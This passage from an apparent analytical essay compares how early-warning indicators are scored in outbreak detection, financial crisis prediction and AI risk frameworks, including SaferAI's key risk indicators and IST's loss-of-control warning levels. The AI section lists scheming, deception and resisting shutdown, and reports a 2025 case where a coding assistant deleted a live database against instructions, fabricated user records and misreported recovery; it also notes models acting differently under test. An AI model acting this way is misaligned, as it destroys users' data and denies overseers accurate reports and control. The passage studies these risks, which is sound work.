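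The choice of rule can change which detector looks better. Jiang and colleagues tested two detectors besides SaTScan on the simulated influenza outbreaks. One of them, a statistical scan for clusters of cases, compared badly with the other when investigators reacted to every alarm, but waiting for a second day improved its performance and narrowed the gap. The best rule also depends on the disease. Waiting sped up SaTScan's detection of influenza, but for outbreaks of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* it helped only when false alarms had to be very rare.

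Neither version of the curve accounts for when doctors would have noticed the outbreak without an alarm. Shen, Wong and Cooper (2006), in *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve*, propose plotting the time between the alarm and the point when doctors would be expected to notice. An alarm on day 5 gains 10 days if doctors would have noticed on day 15, but nothing if they would have noticed on day 4. This is the closest equivalent in outbreak detection to a forecast's lead time, though it requires estimating when doctors would have noticed.

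An average delay, like an average lead time, can combine frequent misses and fast detection in one number. *Evaluating Outbreak-Detection Methods Using Simulations* (Kleinman and Abrams, 2006) separates the two by adding time to the ROC curve as a third axis. In the simplest of the paper's three versions, the researcher draws an ROC curve for the outbreaks detected by the end of each day, then places the curves in order to form a surface. The volume under the surface is 1 if the detector finds every outbreak at the first possible moment without false alarms. In the paper's simulations, the three versions gave similar volumes, all much smaller than the ordinary area under the ROC curve, which gives full credit for late detection.

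Kleinman and Abrams recommend the volume because it combines hit rate, false alarms and speed in a single number. However, a fast detector that misses many outbreaks can have the same volume as a slow one that misses few. Someone who knows how soon an alarm must come does not need the whole surface. If a health department can stop an outbreak only by acting within five days, and needs two of them to organise its response, it should compare detectors on the ROC curve for day three.

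### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Statisticians can calculate roughly how much delay a given false-alarm rate requires. The calculation is simplest for a cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence for a change over successive observations. Several fairly high counts in a row are less likely to be chance than a single high count.

Suppose a district normally has an average of *a* cases a week, and an outbreak would raise the average to *b*. If weekly counts vary in the simplest random way (a Poisson distribution), then after a week with *x* cases the running total changes by

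x × ln(b/a) − (b − a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold. If an outbreak would double cases from 5 to 10, a week with 10 cases adds 1.93 to the total and a week with 5 cases takes away 1.53. The total rises only in weeks with eight cases or more.

Once the outbreak has started, the total rises by an average of b × ln(b/a) − (b − a) a week. This is the information that each observation carries about the change. A standard approximation, which rests on work that the mathematician Gary Lorden published in 1971, is

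average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

For the doubling, the information is 1.93 a week. With one false alarm a year, the delay is ln(52) ÷ 1.93, or about 2 weeks. With one a decade, it is ln(520) ÷ 1.93, or about 3.2 weeks. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a little over a week to the delay, so a department facing outbreaks of this size can have both fast detection and few false alarms.

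A rise from 5 cases to 6 is much harder to detect. The information is only 0.094 a week, about a twentieth as much, and the formula gives a delay of 42 weeks at one false alarm a year. But the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very far apart compared with the delay, and here they are not. A finer approximation uses the threshold *h*:

time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ I₀

average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) ÷ I₁

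I₁ is the information per week during the outbreak, and I₀ is the average amount each normal week would lower the total if the total could fall below zero. The table compares the two approximations.

| Rise in weekly cases | False alarms | Delay, simple formula | Delay, finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | One a year | 2.0 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 5 to 10 | One a decade | 3.2 weeks | 2.9 weeks |
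| 5 to 6 | One a year | 42 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 5 to 6 | One a decade | 67 weeks | 31 weeks |

The simple formula works well for the doubling but greatly overstates the delay for the small rise. Even so, many outbreaks would be over within 12 weeks, so a long delay in detecting a weak signal often means missing it.

Better data can solve this problem, but moving the threshold cannot. If ten similar districts all rise from 5 weekly cases to 6, their combined count rises from 50 to 60, which carries ten times as much information as the rise in one district. At one false alarm a year, the finer approximation gives a delay of about three weeks for the combined count. Combining the districts would be a mistake if only one of them had an outbreak, because one extra case a week would be hard to detect in a total of about 50.

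These calculations assume that counts hold steady at a known normal level, then jump to a known higher level and stay there. Real outbreaks usually build up and fade, and normal counts vary with the season, so the figures are best treated as a rough guide to what a good detector could achieve.

By the same reasoning, there is a limit to how early a forecast can come. If the signs of a banking crisis appear three years ahead and it takes a year to distinguish them from ordinary fluctuations, the lead time is two years. An authority that demands fewer false alarms will have to wait longer, leaving it less time to act.

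### Tests on simulated outbreaks

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 detection algorithms on artificial weekly case counts. They generated 100 series of 624 weeks for each of 42 combinations of average count, trend, season and random variation. Most series had four past outbreaks of varying size, which could distort an algorithm's estimate of the normal level. They then added one more outbreak to the last 49 weeks and checked whether the algorithms found it. Varying the outbreak sizes brought the total to 210,000 series. The table gives the results for nine of the algorithms, averaged over all the series.

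| Algorithm | False-alarm rate, by week | Outbreaks with an alarm | Outbreaks with an alarm in the first week | Share of alarm weeks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Periodic Poisson regression | 3.3% | 67.8% | 56.6% | 42.3% |
| CDC historical limits | 3.6% | 45.0% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
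| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% | 21.2% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 24.7% |
| Bayes 2 | 9.4% | 80.8% | 69.4% | 25.0% |
| CUSUM with regression baseline | 44.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% | 9.9% |
| OutbreakP | 59.9% | 70.4% | 67.9% | 6.5% |

No algorithm combined a high hit rate with few false alarms. The two strictest in the table missed more than half of the outbreaks, while the CUSUM caught 84 per cent but was in alarm in nearly half of all normal weeks. Periodic Poisson regression was still plainly better than the CDC method, as it had slightly fewer false alarms and caught one and a half times as many outbreaks. OutbreakP gave an alarm in the first week of 68 per cent of outbreaks, but it was also in alarm in 60 per cent of normal weeks.

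EARS C1 and EARS C3 have similar false-alarm rates, and C1 catches 66 per cent of outbreaks against 54 per cent for C3. The difference is much larger in the first-week column, where C1 catches 57 per cent and C3 less than 9 per cent. C3 combines evidence from several successive periods, which delays its response to a sudden jump.

Much of this depends on the shape of the simulated outbreaks. Bédubourg and Le Strat spread the cases over time with a lognormal curve. If its unit is a week, about half of the cases arrive in the first week and more than nine-tenths within two, so an algorithm that misses the first week has few cases left to detect. Jiang and colleagues used outbreaks of 30 to 60 days in which the daily number of cases rose by a constant amount until the midpoint. Only 3 to 12 per cent of those cases came in the first week, and waiting for a second day of alarm often helped.

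The shape may partly explain why the CUSUM did so badly, although in theory it should detect a lasting change quickly. Bédubourg and Le Strat note that CUSUMs may be valuable for detecting gradual events rather than one-week spikes. They also ran each algorithm with its recommended or default settings, so the false-alarm rate of 44 per cent reflects one choice of threshold, and a stricter one would have lowered it. To compare the methods themselves, a researcher would need to set them all to the same false-alarm rate.

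Kuang, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms*, did this with three algorithms. They took daily reports of eight diseases, each from ten Chinese counties, and inserted 7,088 outbreaks into the data for 2008 and 2009. They based the timing of the cases on published accounts of real outbreaks, and varied the number of cases from half to three times the normal count. They chose settings that would give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, or one false alarm every 20 days.

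| Algorithm | Actual false-alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 5.1% | 56.0% | 2.4 days |
| CUSUM | 5.9% | 58.7% | 2.5 days |
| Moving percentile | 4.9% | 69.7% | 1.7 days |

The moving percentile method, which compares each day's count with those from the same time of year in the past, had both the highest hit rate and the shortest delay. Because the false-alarm rates were nearly equal, this is good evidence that it was the better method for these data and did not just have a looser threshold. The delay runs to the first correct alarm, so it leaves out the 30 to 44 per cent of outbreaks that never had one. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a national office that followed all 80 combinations of county and disease would have about four false alarms a day.

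After allowing for other differences, Kuang and colleagues found that algorithms detected outbreaks of diseases with a short incubation period, such as dysentery, 2.8 days sooner than outbreaks of hepatitis A, which has a long one. But the hit rate for the short-incubation diseases was almost 10 percentage points lower. Kuang and colleagues suggest that fast outbreaks are intense but soon over, so an algorithm either finds them quickly or misses them. An average delay that leaves out the missed outbreaks therefore makes such a disease look easy to monitor.

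Increasing an outbreak's size by one multiple of the normal count raised the hit rate by 16 percentage points and shortened the delay by about half a day. A researcher can therefore improve a detector's results by simulating larger outbreaks. Results for the same algorithm can also differ widely between tests. At its looser setting, EARS C3 caught nearly all the outbreaks in the hidden Markov study described earlier, but in the tests by Bédubourg and Le Strat it caught only 54 per cent and raised more false alarms.

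More simulation cannot remove this uncertainty. Kleinman and Abrams point out that adding simulated outbreaks can make the estimated hit rate as precise as desired, but each day of real data provides only one test for false alarms. Even a precise hit rate applies only to outbreaks like the simulated ones, which is also a concern with simulated AI incidents. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 evaluations, identified this limitation as the main weakness of simulations, and recommended using several kinds of evaluation together. At a minimum, a study should report its results separately for fast and slow outbreaks, and for small and large ones.

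### Lead times that vary from place to place

Wastewater monitoring gives real lead times to compare with the simulated ones. Infected people shed the coronavirus in their stools, sometimes before they feel ill enough to see a doctor, so its concentration in sewage may rise before hospital admissions do. Schenk, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater*, compared the two at 189 American treatment plants in 2023 and 2024. Wastewater led admissions by 2 to 12 days, depending on the state, according to the summary in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025).

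A hospital that needs a week to arrange extra staff could rely on a 12-day lead but not a 2-day one, and it could not tell from a national average which to expect. The lead can also change over time. Schenk and colleagues found a smaller gap between the wastewater and hospital peaks in the winter wave, around January 2024, than in the wave of the previous September. A hospital that had planned around its September lead might have had less notice than it expected in January.

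Results from other places vary as much. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* (2025) found that peaks in wastewater came an average of 5.2 days before peaks in reported cases. In Scotland, *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* (2025) found a lead of about two days over hospital admissions. The lead also varies by virus. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* (2025), from a city of a million people, reports a lead over diagnoses of five days for the coronavirus and nine or ten for influenza, but none for RSV, a common cause of lung infections in infants. The influenza result may not hold elsewhere. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* (2025) cites several studies that found no consistent lead, and one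 in which wastewater lagged ordinary influenza surveillance by about a week.

Many of these figures come from comparing peaks, or from shifting one series against the other until they match best. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (2026), for example, tests every shift from 30 days before to 15 days after to find the highest correlation with each of 15 health indicators. This is a sensible way to find which series moves first, but nobody can recognise a peak until it has passed, and the best shift is known only once both series are complete. A health department has to decide on the day whether a high reading is the start of a wave. It also loses the time spent collecting and analysing the sample, which could be most of a two-day lead.

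Comparing peaks doesn't produce a false-alarm rate either, because it involves no threshold and no alarms. According to the Scottish study, officials may mistake a random fluctuation for a real rise, which may lead some to distrust the data. If officials wait for more samples to confirm the rise, they lose some of the lead time. Another estimate of the average lead would be less useful to a hospital than a study that set an alarm threshold in advance and counted both the false alarms and the waves with at least a week's warning.

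## Checking whether a good score will last

Indicators usually score better on the crises known when they were built than on later ones. Researchers who know when those crises came can, even unintentionally, choose the indicator, trend and threshold to fit them. An indicator can also easily match a short list of crises by luck. There are separate checks for hindsight and luck.

### Few crises, most of them linked

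Aldasoro and colleagues compare their indicators on 19 crises, 12 of which belong to the global financial crisis. Anything that happened to be unusually high around the world in 2005 and 2006, such as the price of a metal, would have given an alarm before all 12. It would then need to catch only one of the other seven crises to meet the two-thirds rule.

Even if all 19 crises were independent, the household debt service ratio's 13 hits would be compatible with a true hit rate from about 43 to 87 per cent. The ratio also passed its threshold before four of the six pre-2000 crises, which is reassuring because those crises had nothing to do with 2008. But four out of six is compatible with a true rate from 22 to 96 per cent.

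A significance test estimates how often a useless indicator would score just as well by luck. Simple tests treat every month as separate evidence, so they greatly overstate the evidence when crises come in waves. *Predicting Financial Crises* (El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz, 2013) instead uses a bootstrap, a simulation that rearranges the data thousands of times. Von Schweinitz's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Macroeconomic Risk* (2013), includes the article and gives the details.

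To test indicators of currency crises, researchers took the crisis record of 20 countries from 1970 to 2003 and cut it into 12-month blocks, each covering all the countries. They joined randomly drawn blocks into an invented history and then shuffled the countries. This preserved waves of crises that hit several countries at once but removed any connection between the crises and the indicators. They then searched for the best thresholds, just as they had with the real data, and recorded the score. They repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of invented histories that scored at least as well as the real one. Because each invented history gets its own search for thresholds, the test allows for the luck involved in that search.

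This method fails when all the crises happen at once. In the data on euro-area government debt, five of 11 countries had a crisis, all near the end of the record. El-Shagi and colleagues therefore left the crises where they were and simulated the indicators, preserving the indicators' usual swings and their tendency to move together across countries.

The table gives p-values for indices that combine many indicators. One version of each index uses thresholds and weights chosen for usefulness, and the other uses those chosen for the noise-to-signal ratio.

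| Target event | p-value, chosen for usefulness | p-value, chosen for noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Currency crises | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Banking crises | 0.002 | 0.216 |
| Costly asset price booms | 0.010 | 0.016 |

Most of these results are very unlikely to be due to luck. The exception is the banking-crisis index chosen for its noise-to-signal ratio, which a set of useless indicators would match more than one time in five.

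A statistically significant indicator can still be almost useless. Banking crises were a highly significant warning of currency crises, but their usefulness was close to zero because each one counted as an alarm for only one month, while the test required an alarm in 25.

### Thresholds fitted to the crises they are scored on

The usual check is to fit the threshold or model on one part of the record and score it on another. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) did this with data on 15 advanced economies and 22 crises between 1970 and 2016. It compared a logit model, which converts a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, with four machine-learning methods. It scored each method first on the data used to fit it, then on forecasts for each quarter from mid-2005 to the end of 2016, using only data from before that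 quarter. The scores below measure relative usefulness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always or never giving an alarm.

| Method | Score on the data used for fitting | Score on later quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.990 | −0.003 |
| Nearest neighbours (similar past quarters) | 0.955 | −0.062 |
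| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 |

The random forest scored almost perfectly on the old data but was worthless on the new data. Beutel and colleagues argue that a near-perfect score is itself a reason for suspicion. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 80 per cent in half of all quarters and 20 per cent in the other half. Someone who knew these chances exactly would still miss a fifth of the pre-crisis quarters and give false alarms in a fifth of the quiet ones, which gives a relative usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on such data has fitted chance patterns that will not recur.

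Simple models can fail too. The logit with only general economic variables, such as growth and inflation, fell from 0.202 to −0.236. The full logit rose from 0.511 to 0.605, but this doesn't show that it works better on new data. Nine of the 22 crises began in 2008 or later, so the later quarters mostly test whether the model could predict one global crisis. An earlier study by Holopainen and Sarlin found that machine learning performed better than the logit on later data. Beutel and colleagues think this is because more than 95 per cent of that study's pre-crisis quarters fell in the test period, which left the first models very few to train on.

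It also matters which quarters researchers hold out. If they hold out the second quarter of 2006 but fit the model on the first and third, they test it on almost the same data they fitted it on. Ordinary cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly fit a model on most of the data and test it on the rest, has this weakness. Beutel and colleagues find that its scores are often closer to those on the fitted data than to those on later quarters. It is safer to hold out a whole crisis with its warning window, and to hold out different countries' crises together if they were part of the same wave.

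A test on later years also needs a gap between the fitting data and the test period. With a 12-quarter horizon, it takes three years to confirm that no crisis followed a given quarter. A forecast made at the start of 2006 can therefore use only quarters up to the start of 2003, plus any later ones that a crisis has already followed. For the same reason, Edison stopped fitting in April 1995, more than two years before Thailand's devaluation in July 1997.

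The hold-out data provide an independent test only once. If researchers adjust the model after a poor result and test it again on the same years, they have begun to fit the model to those years as well.

### Using only what was known at the time

During a lending boom, nobody can be sure whether credit has risen for good or will fall back. A trend calculated ten years later includes the fall, so it runs well below the peak and the boom looks obvious. The gap between credit and its trend looks smaller during the boom, because a trend calculated then rises with credit.

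Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, used data on 41 economies to measure how much hindsight improves an indicator's score. In one method, they predicted a country's credit from its level about seven years earlier and treated the error as the credit gap. When they measured credit per person and estimated a separate equation for each country, using the full record instead of only the data up to each date raised the AUC by an average of 0.26. Without hindsight, the indicator was never significantly better than chance. But when they measured credit relative to GDP and estimated one equation for all countries together, hindsight made almost no difference. The advantage depends on the method, so researchers have to check it each time.

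Even this test was only "quasi real time", because Drehmann and Yetman cut off the data at each date but used figures that included later revisions. A stricter test would use the figures as first published, which requires an archive of old releases.

The list of crises can also change afterwards. Edison counts a currency crisis when an index of market pressure rises more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. A very large crisis raises both the average and the standard deviation, so smaller ones can drop off the list. Malaysia had five crises when the data ended in April 1995, but only one, in 1997, when the data ran to 1999. Correct warnings of the earlier five would become false alarms on the new list. Edison also tried a fixed rule, under which a crisis is a fall of at least 25 per cent in the currency that also exceeds the previous year's by at least 10 per cent. Under that rule,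 every crisis identified with the shorter run of data was still counted when later data were added.

### Trying many indicators and reporting the best

If the 89 indicators that Alessi and Detken tested had all been useless and independent of one another, there would still have been a 99 per cent chance that at least one would pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level. Many of them were versions of the same series, which reduces that chance but does not eliminate it.

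El-Shagi and colleagues could retest 50 of these indicators, and 17 were significant at the 0.1 per cent level. If all 50 were useless, chance would produce an average of 0.05 such results.

The 17 overlap, however. Versions of four series (housing investment, total investment, consumption and output) made up 61 per cent of the weight in the combined index chosen for usefulness.

Researchers can choose the indicators on economic grounds before looking at any scores, as Beutel and colleagues did. They can also test the whole set at once. El-Shagi and colleagues combine the p-values of all the candidates and calculate how often a set of useless indicators would do as well. Researchers who want to report only the best indicator can repeat the whole search in each simulated history and compare the best real score with the best simulated ones. They also need to count the warning windows, crisis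 lists and versions of each series that they tried and dropped.

### The record on new crises

Edison's test on the Asian crises of 1997 had mixed results. In Thailand, six indicators were in alarm in May and June 1997, just before the devaluation. But in December 1996, the four countries with the highest estimated probabilities of a crisis were Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia. Malaysia and the Philippines ranked slightly lower, and Indonesia and Korea, which both had major crises, ranked much lower. Brazil's probability was only 33 per cent, and the system could never give any country more than 50 per cent.

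Berg and Pattillo asked how well the same kind of system would have worked if the International Monetary Fund had been using it in 1996. Their results depend heavily on the cut-off, the probability at which the alarm goes off. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, a cut-off of 50 per cent caught only 9 per cent of crisis episodes, and 44 per cent of the alarms were false. A cut-off of 25 per cent caught 41 per cent of episodes, but 63 per cent of the alarms were false.

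El-Shagi and colleagues later tested the signals method on 24 currency crises between January 1996 and June 2003, updating the thresholds as they went. The combined index had a usefulness of 0.041, about 8 per cent of the 0.5 that a perfect index would have scored. This was still highly significant, so the index did contain information about the new crises. The version chosen for its noise-to-signal ratio gave only eight signals in seven and a half years, spread over three of the 24 crises. Its ratio was better than on the old data, even though it missed the other 21 crises.

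In discussing the 2008 crisis, von Schweinitz cites Rose and Spiegel's *Cross-country causes and consequences of the crisis* (2011) as evidence that many indicator systems perform poorly on new data. The thesis also explains how an indicator that passes a test on new data can still be of little use. If it follows the same worldwide cycle as the crises, it may show that danger is rising everywhere but not which countries are most exposed.

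The logit model of Beutel and colleagues did much better on the 2008 crisis and would have given warning in many countries. But they chose its variables a decade later, when economists already knew that a boom in credit and house prices had preceded the crisis. Holding out the later years when fitting the model does not remove that kind of hindsight.

An indicator with a good record in one group of countries may not do as well in another. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Early Warning Indicators* (Yildirim and Sanyal, 2022) describes a study by Geršl and Jašová of 36 emerging economies. In those economies, the credit-to-GDP gap, often the best single indicator in advanced economies, did worse than simple credit growth at almost every horizon that matters for policy.

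Even a real improvement in a score may make little practical difference. Drehmann and Yetman compared the standard credit-to-GDP gap, with an AUC of 0.77, with their best alternative, with an AUC of 0.80. At the thresholds they chose, both gave an alarm in 66 per cent of pre-crisis quarters. The standard gap gave false alarms in 29 per cent of normal quarters and the alternative in 27 per cent. Over ten normal years, a user could expect about three years of false alarms from either indicator, with about one quarter fewer from the alternative.

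### Scoring the BIS table for June 2017

Aldasoro and colleagues published a table of their indicators as of June 2017, marking in red those past the main threshold. Canada, China and Hong Kong were red on both the credit-to-GDP gap and the total debt service ratio. Under the three-year rule, these alarms would be correct if a banking crisis began by June 2020.

None of the three had a systemic banking crisis in that time, so all three alarms count as false. The Chinese authorities took over a troubled regional lender, Baoshang Bank, in May 2019, but the banking system as a whole kept working.

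Three false alarms are weak evidence against the indicators. Aldasoro and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a crisis follows about half of all alarms. At that rate, three independent alarms would all be false one time in eight. If only 5 per cent of quarters precede a crisis, an alarm from the credit gap has about a 17 per cent chance of being right, and three would all be false more than half the time. The economies of Hong Kong and mainland China are also closely linked, so the three alarms were not fully independent.

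The Chinese property developer Evergrande defaulted in December 2021, four and a half years after the date of the table and outside the three-year limit that Aldasoro and colleagues had set. Supporters of the credit gap could argue that the Chinese alarm was early rather than wrong, since the gap often gives its first alarm five to seven years before a crisis. But if they can extend the limit afterwards, they never have to count any alarm as false.

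Turkey's result depends on the choice of target event. Its total debt service ratio was also red, and Yildirim and Sanyal date a Turkish currency crisis to August 2018. A currency crisis does not count as a banking crisis, but if the target includes both, the alarm came 14 months ahead.

### Alarms that prevent the crisis

Governments acted before it was clear whether the alarms of 2017 were right. Canada tightened its stress test for mortgage borrowers in January 2018, and Hong Kong had raised its countercyclical capital buffer to 2.5 per cent by January 2019. If such measures prevented a crisis, the alarms were correct, but they are still counted as false in the table.

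Suppose that an indicator gives 100 alarms, that crises would follow 40 of them if nobody acted, and that another 10 crises come without an alarm. With no action, the hit rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. If the authorities respond to every alarm and prevent half of the 40 crises, 20 crises come with an alarm and 10 without. The hit rate falls to 67 per cent, and the share of alarms followed by a crisis falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If the authorities prevented all 40, the hit rate would be zero. Testing the indicator on held-out later years cannot correct this, because the data for those years also show only what happened after the authorities acted.

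One option is to score the indicator on years before anyone acted on it. Aldasoro and colleagues cite evidence that similar variables have predicted crises since the 1870s. They also warn that new regulation may have weakened the relationship, so the old record may no longer apply. Another option is to count "would-be" crises, as Detken and colleagues did, though this relies on experts' judgement.

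Researchers could also compare alarms that authorities acted on with alarms they ignored. If crises followed 40 per cent of the ignored alarms and 20 per cent of those acted on, the 40 per cent figure would be the better guide to the indicator's accuracy. But authorities are more likely to act when the danger looks greatest, so the ignored alarms would be the less serious ones. The comparison would then understate both the indicator's accuracy and the effect of acting.

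### Indicators that people learn to manage

Once an indicator triggers a rule, people affected by the rule have a reason to change the indicator. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. For example, if a high credit gap forces banks to hold more capital, they may arrange for other lenders to make the riskier loans. A gap based on bank lending alone would then stay low while total debt kept growing. Similarly, an AI model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

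A broader measure is harder to manipulate. The BIS credit data that Drehmann and Yetman use cover borrowing from all domestic and foreign sources, so moving a loan from a bank to another lender does not reduce the total. The total could still miss obligations that do not count as credit.

The international rules on bank capital, known as Basel III, do not tie the buffer mechanically to the credit gap. Authorities must also consider other information, so there is less to gain from managing any one number. But this discretion makes it easier for an authority to explain away an alarm it would prefer to ignore, and harder for outsiders to score its decisions.

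A regulator can also track a second measure of the same risk, one that no rule uses. If the two measures moved together for years but diverge soon after the rule takes effect, the regulator has reason to suspect that people are managing the first. This check can be done before another crisis occurs, whereas it could take decades to observe enough crises to calculate a separate hit rate for the years since the rule began.

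## Which AI risk metrics are offered as warnings, and how they are scored now

Most metrics that researchers offer as warnings of AI disasters are recent proposals, and they lack the decades of data and dozens of crises that economists can use to score credit indicators. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. It adapts the "key risk indicators" of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale of warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows an index from bank regulation.

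| Metric | Event it warns of | Threshold | Lead time | Hit rate and false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key risk indicators | Harm above a chosen limit, such as $500 million in damage | A test score for each risk, with one fictional example | Not stated | Not stated |
| IST warning levels | Loss of human control over an AI system | Written descriptions of each level | Not stated | Not stated |
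| Capability Surge Index | Failures that spread across AI companies | None given | Not stated | Not stated |

### Key risk indicators

Campos and colleagues define a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for a risk. For AI developers, the most important indicators are models' scores on tests of dangerous skills. Developers should also track outside signals, such as criminals' use of language models. Each indicator has a threshold, which is paired with a second threshold for how well the safeguards must work. If a model crosses the first threshold, the developer must meet the second or pause development.

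Each pair should keep the risk below a limit that the developer, or ideally a regulator, has set beforehand. In the paper's fictional example, when a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to quantify the link between test scores and risks.

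They suggest asking experts to supply the link. For instance, a panel could decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. This gives the threshold a practical meaning without requiring any past disasters, but if the experts are wrong, there is no record of events that would reveal the error.

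Even a perfectly set threshold would score badly in a table like Finley's. Suppose the experts are right, and a model that has just passed 60 per cent brings a 1 per cent chance of the damage each year if the extra security is not in place. With a one-year warning window, 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false. They could still be worth acting on, and the high false-alarm share would not mean that the threshold was in the wrong place.

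The framework comes closest to offering a lead time in its advice on planning. Developers can use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it, to anticipate which thresholds the next model will cross. They can then prepare the safeguards before training begins. This would give them advance notice of the alarm, but they still would not know how long after the alarm any harm would occur.

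### Thresholds in company policies

A later SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or below on setting quantitative thresholds of this kind for key risk indicators, which means that their policies barely mentioned them or did not mention them at all. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful, so two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether there had been an alarm.

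OpenAI was more specific about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds is crossed when, for several months, improvements as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. An outsider could estimate roughly when that happened. But the warning would come late, because the faster progress has to last for months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would already have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace.

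Infrequent testing also delays alarms. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, so a model could pass a threshold almost three months before anyone noticed. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or below for committing to a testing schedule.

Companies can also drop a threshold. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft policy included specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for hacking. The final policy, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. Grok 4's results would count as an alarm under the draft but not under the final version, so anyone scoring xAI's record would have to choose which version to use.

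The SaferAI scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The criteria come from SaferAI's own framework, so a low score partly reflects how far a company's approach differs from that framework. Some companies may have stricter, unpublished thresholds. The review also predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026.

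### Warning levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take their method from intelligence agencies, which developed it during the Cold War. Analysts list the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack, then look for evidence of them. The IST list has seven kinds of AI behaviour:

- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators
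- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing a goal that developers did not intend
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear and how often.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of the behaviours anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
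| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several incidents, or two behaviours appearing together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Level 5 is essentially the target event, so the lower levels are the alarms. Level 1 is a poor alarm because researchers have already seen all seven behaviours. The scheme has no rule for when an old finding stops counting, so the Level 1 alarm would never turn off. The level could also rise only because researchers ran more tests.

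It is unclear whether the higher levels require all of their conditions or just one. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore involved these three behaviours, concealment and measurable harm, which are all conditions for level 4, but it was a single incident. The world reached level 4 in 2025 if any one condition is enough, but may be closer to level 2 if all are necessary. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the current level is.

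They also give no lead time, but they warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and there may be too little time left to contain them. Anyone who needs time to act would have to respond at level 2 or 3. Telling those two levels apart is a matter of judgement, because it depends on whether incidents are "sporadic" or show "consistent patterns".

There is still a good case for descriptive levels. Analysts don't need a history of events to describe the steps towards a disaster that has never happened, as Cold War analysts did when they looked for signs of a missile attack. A precise threshold on the wrong test could easily be less useful than a sensible description of what to look for.

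Levels are also easy to communicate. Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases work in a similar way. IST ran two crisis exercises and found that policymakers and AI researchers had very different ideas of what losing control of an AI system could mean. Officials could understand "level 3" without knowing about hit rates, and could agree beforehand how to respond to it, which would shorten the lead time they need. These advantages don't make the levels accurate. A simple first check is to give several analysts the same incidents and see whether they choose the same level.

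### An index modelled on the credit-to-GDP gap

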